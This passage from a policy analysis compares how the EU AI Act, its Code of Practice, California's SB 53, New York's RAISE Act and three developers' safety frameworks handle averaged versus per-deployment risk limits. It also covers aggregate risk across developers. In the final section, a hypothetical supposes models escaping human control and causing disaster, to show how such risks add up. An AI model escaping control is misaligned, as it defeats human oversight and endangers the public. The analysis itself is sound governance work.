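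In the ambulance example, this rule selects the "nobody worse off" setting, which means eight more deaths a year. That may be justified to avoid doubling the risk to 100,000 people. It would be much harder to defend if the villages had 100 people, and none of the arguments gives a formula for how many extra deaths are justified to protect a group of a given size. A regulator could allow exceptions when protecting a small group would leave others much worse off, and require the developer to compensate that group.

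Compensation works best for financial losses that occur independently. Suppose each of a million users has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI agent's mistakes. The expected cost is $10 per user a year. If the losses are independent, a fund of $20 million covers them in about 99.8 percent of years. If the same yearly chance comes from a single flaw that would hit every user at once, the expected cost is still $10 each, but the bill would be $1 trillion, which the fund could not cover.

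Deaths are harder to compensate than lesser harms, and an equal risk for everyone does not make a mass disaster acceptable. The ex ante argument judges a risk by each person's chance of harm beforehand. Like an average, it does not distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of killing all million patients at once from a million patients each facing an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, so a separate limit on severe failures is still needed.

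Consent can justify relying on an average risk only if people know their own risk. If a patient with the rare blood disorder is told that the scheduling system has a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death, but their own risk is 1 in 1,000, they have not agreed to the risk they face. A regulator could require developers to tell people the risk for their own group wherever it differs much from the average, and to let them refuse.

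## What AI laws and company safety frameworks require

The main AI laws and company safety frameworks set no numerical limit on the probability of harm. Most have the developer decide whether each model is safe enough to release, so they resemble a per-deployment standard. In this section, a deployment means the release of one model. Some rules also cover a model's combined risks, but none limits the total risk from all models.

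### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. As Koessler and colleagues note, Article 9(5) requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep risk acceptable both for "each hazard" and for the system overall. A system with 20 hazards could therefore fail the requirement even if each hazard is acceptable on its own.

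However, the test applies to the system as a whole, so the provider can still assess everyone a hazard affects as one group. A hiring tool that is usually right about most applicants but often wrong about a small group could pass.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), but the code is voluntary and they may show compliance in other ways. The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

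A developer that signs the code must identify its model's large-scale risks, such as help with cyberattacks, and estimate their probability and severity. It must then define risk tiers, mainly by what the model can do, and explain how it will decide whether each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, because tests may underestimate the model's abilities and attackers may get around safeguards. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

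The code is a per-deployment standard, but each developer chooses its own limit. A developer may also express its estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers, which makes it hard to judge whether the overall risk is too high. If "moderate" means up to 1 in 1,000 a year, three moderate risks could add up to 3 in 1,000.

Tiers based on capability also don't account for how many people use a model. A model with a billion users can be in the same tier as one with a million, even if it does a thousand times as much harm. The code partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment when a model's use changes materially, but it doesn't define how much growth is material. Developers must also update their reports on their most capable models every six months unless the models haven't changed, so growth in use alone may not trigger an update.

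### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to certain kinds of disaster that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition gives no probability at which a risk becomes material.

The words "single incident" in SB 53 exclude harm that builds up gradually. If a model helped criminals steal $5 million in each of 1,000 unrelated attacks, the $5 billion total would not count. The law therefore mainly covers severe failures and leaves out most of the losses that would dominate an average.

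California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, their thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" (quoted from the law in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). The law does not limit how much catastrophic risk a developer may take. A large developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

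A California Legislature analysis of the bill puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. That is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the rule covers.

SB 53 enforces whatever standard a developer has written for itself, without specifying whether it must hold on average or at every deployment. This gives developers a reason to be vague, because a company can almost never be said to break a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, unlike a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000.

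New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures, 50 people and $1 billion, as Anterola and colleagues note. An earlier version of the bill would have set a per-deployment standard, though without a numerical risk limit, by banning developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act is closer to California's approach.

### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

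Of the three companies, Anthropic has changed its framework the most in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists it as version 2.2, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.2 by April. When Anterola and colleagues compared the frameworks in July 2026, they used OpenAI's version 2, from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025.

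All three frameworks judge one model at a time. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. For example, a model reaches the "High" level for cyber risk if it can automate attacks from start to finish "against reasonably hardened targets". These thresholds are stricter than a standard based on averages in one respect, because harmless answers to other users cannot offset a dangerous ability. But they don't account for how likely anyone is to use that ability for harm.

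Google DeepMind's thresholds are closer to a limit on risk. Its cyber threshold applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold has no figure for "severe" and no period for adding up the harm, so two assessors could agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether a model had reached it.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety framework has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. To show that a model is safe enough, a developer should argue convincingly that it brings "no significant increase in likelihood of individual users or small teams causing catastrophic harm". Whether a model meets this standard depends on whether "likelihood" refers to each user or to all users together. Suppose a model raises each of a billion users' chances of causing a catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. That increase is negligible for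 any one user, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one user causes a catastrophe because of the model is about 10 percent.

Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the lower of these thresholds. Version 2.2 of the framework had also described a possible cyber threshold and left the details for later, but version 3.0 dropped it. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking abilities, but the framework does not oblige it to add safeguards, whatever the results.

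The companies do use averages over time in their thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If "several" means three, both amount to an extra year of progress:

(2 − 1) × 12 months = (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months.

The measured rate of progress depends on the length of the period. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of five times the usual rate for at least three months, and they applied it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Progress was 2.7 times the usual rate when measured from Anthropic's leading model of the previous November, and 3.3 times when measured from the February model. Both figures are below the threshold, but a short burst of progress could exceed five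 times the usual rate and still average less than that over three months.

| Rules | Unit | Kind of standard | Totals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | High-risk AI system | Per-deployment, no number | All hazards of one system |
| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose model | Per-deployment, developer sets the limit | All large-scale risks of one model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Single incident involving a model | Neither | None |
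| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Model | Per-deployment, mostly based on capability | None |

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

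Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Even a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 51 percent overall, and only 28 percent on analysing and evaluating risk.

The scores cover written commitments, so a company could be more careful in practice than its framework suggests. The researchers based their criteria on a proposal that some of them had helped write. The study came before version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, but version 3.2 still contains no numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

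### Averages and worst results in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Developers often test a model for a dangerous ability many times, and the average result can make the model look much safer than the most dangerous result does.

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in two of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues list the same average for Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten attempts in its latest test and three of ten in an earlier one. Comparing only the average number of steps would miss the difference in how often the two models finished the attack.

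An attacker can also keep trying. If GPT-5.5 succeeds 20 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. Two successes in ten are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent, so the chance of at least one success in another ten attempts could be anywhere from about 25 percent to nearly 100 percent.

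Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer should add safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success meets that condition however many attempts the tester makes, so the rule limits the worst result. The rule can also miss a dangerous model. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing all attempts in a ten-attempt test.

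Anthropic's tests for biological weapons show the same contrast. Its researchers compare plans that people write with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores by a factor of 1.97, just under the 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that "no single plan" was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

The statement about single plans is more relevant to a severe failure. Suppose ten people each score 50 without a model, and with its help nine still score 50 and one scores 100. The average rises by only 10 percent, but one person now has a complete plan. A small trial can miss such a person, so finding no dangerous plan is weak evidence that no user could produce one.

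The EU code requires developers to give regulators at least five random samples of a model's answers from each relevant test. These show a regulator what a typical answer looks like, but if 1 in 100 answers is dangerous, five samples have a 95 percent chance of containing none. The code therefore also requires developers to hand over any test records that materially help to explain a risk, which should include the most dangerous results, and it lets the regulator ask for a larger random sample.

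### Proposals for numerical limits

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies decide how much risk they would accept and use that figure to set capability thresholds. Companies would then base release decisions mainly on these thresholds, because capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates. They thought a numerical risk limit should inform the decision but not settle it.

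Other industries have no obvious risk limit to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The period a limit covers also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's business cycle but would not cover harm from a biological weapon that took three years to develop.

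British safety regulation commonly sets two limits on risk. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two limits, a company must keep reducing risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this system, an AI developer could not treat the upper limit as an allowance. It would have to add a cheap safeguard even if its model's risk was already between the two limits.

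*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposes sorting models into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards chosen in advance for each tier. As an illustration, it suggests that an 85 percent chance of fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable and a 95 percent chance might not, while for serious harm a 1 percent chance might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance might not.

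These examples fit a single limit on expected harm only if the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one. If it is 1,000 times as bad, and the minor harm counts as 1 unit, the acceptable 1 percent chance of serious harm carries an expected harm of 10 units, while the unacceptable 95 percent chance of minor harm carries only 0.95. A regulator who copied the examples without checking the severities could therefore be stricter about minor harms than about serious ones.

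Caputo and colleagues would let a developer choose the cheapest safeguards that bring a model into an acceptable risk tier. They call this a risk budget, but it applies to a single system and doesn't divide a fixed total among several. Alternatively, a regulator could require certain safeguards, such as protection against model theft, whatever they cost. That may be wiser while nobody can reliably measure how much each safeguard reduces risk.

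Anterola and colleagues went further in 2026 and calculated the expected harm from cybercrime for each way of releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview. One part of the calculation covers ransomware attacks on large companies. They assume that criminals would make 5,000 extra attempts a year, succeed 60 percent of the time and do $4 million of damage per success:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

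They add similar figures for nine other kinds of attack, then adjust the total for who can use the model. The range in the table reflects uncertainty about the current cost of cybercrime, which they estimate at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year.

| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model free to download | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
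| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

To keep a model's total harm below the comparison figure of $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what they would have if the model were open to anyone through its service. Because the limit applies to total yearly harm, it becomes harder to meet as use grows. The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, but this limit is stricter because SB 53 applies the figure to a single incident.

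About 73 percent of the $67.9 billion comes from ordinary crimes such as phishing and business fraud, rather than from the ability that prompted the calculation. By the same method, a model that could not finish any simulated network attack would still cause $49.9 billion of extra harm a year, about 50 times the limit. A regulator who applied the limit as it stands would have to reject much weaker public models too.

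The calculation also leaves out how AI helps defenders, and the figures for restricted access are the researchers' assumptions. Even if defensive AI cancelled all the extra harm from ordinary crimes, the remaining $18.25 billion would exceed the limit. The ransomware estimate could also be too low, because it counts only additional attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50 to 60 percent, the harm would increase by another $20 billion.

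Anterola and colleagues tried the same method for biological weapons but could not produce a number. Modern biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no record to check their estimates against. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, suggest using broad bands, such as powers of ten, where precise probabilities are unavailable. These can help a developer decide which risks to address first. But bands are a poor way to monitor a total, because a model's risk could triple and still stay within a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

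### Who answers for the total

Suppose ten companies each release a model with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of escaping human control and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 1 percent. If each company had set its limit at 1 in 1,000, all ten would be within their limits, and nobody would have to justify the combined 1 percent risk.

Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind warns in its framework that its precautions will protect society only if other developers take similar ones. But neither company can limit what its competitors release.

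The experts who led the drafting of the EU code expected its rules on large-scale risks to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that the Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. With 300 models as risky as those in the example, the yearly chance of a disaster would be about 26 percent. The drafters wanted the Commission to narrow the rules to the most advanced models. That would reduce the number of assessments but not the total risk from the models outside the rules.

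Adding up risks is harder when criminals can switch between models. Suppose any one of ten equally capable models would let criminals do $10 billion of extra harm a year, and having the other nine as well would not help them do more. A regulator with a limit of $1 billion per model could assign the harm in three ways:

- **Compare each model with a world without AI.** Every model is responsible for $10 billion and fails, although withdrawing just one would not reduce the harm.
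- **Compare each model with its competitors.** The first model is responsible for $10 billion and each later one for nothing. Once all ten are available, every developer can say that withdrawing its own model would make no difference.
- **Divide the harm equally.** Each model is responsible for $1 billion and just passes, although the total is ten times the limit for one model.

OpenAI's framework accounts for competitors through "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what already exists. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. Koessler and colleagues had raised a related concern in 2024, that each company might act recklessly because it expected the others to.

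Comparing a model with its competitors is still reasonable for some decisions. For example, the EU code exempts a developer from its security rules if a more capable model is already free to download. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But the same reasoning cannot justify releasing another model that might escape control, since each one adds a chance of failure.

A shared trigger would at least make companies respond to the same danger together. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as a "High" cyber risk, added safeguards and limited some uses to trusted customers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better in the simulated attack but triggered no formal response, because Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still take precautions, but its framework did not require them. The trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose would have required both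 companies to add safeguards.

Even a shared trigger applies to each model separately, so the total risk can grow as more models pass. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and the public, not companies, should decide how much risk society accepts. The EU's AI Office is well placed to estimate the total because it receives a report on each model that the code covers. It would need comparable numbers in those reports and a yearly limit to compare them with, but the code provides neither.

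A government that set such a limit would also have to decide how to divide it among developers. If the limit were a 1 in 1,000 risk per year, ten developers with equal shares would each be allowed 1 in 10,000. An eleventh could enter only if the others gave up part of their shares or the government had kept some in reserve. Giving existing companies larger shares would protect them from competition. For misuse by criminals who can use any of several models, the government could instead set one limit on the total harm from those models and require every developer to tighten its safeguards if the harm came too close to that limit.
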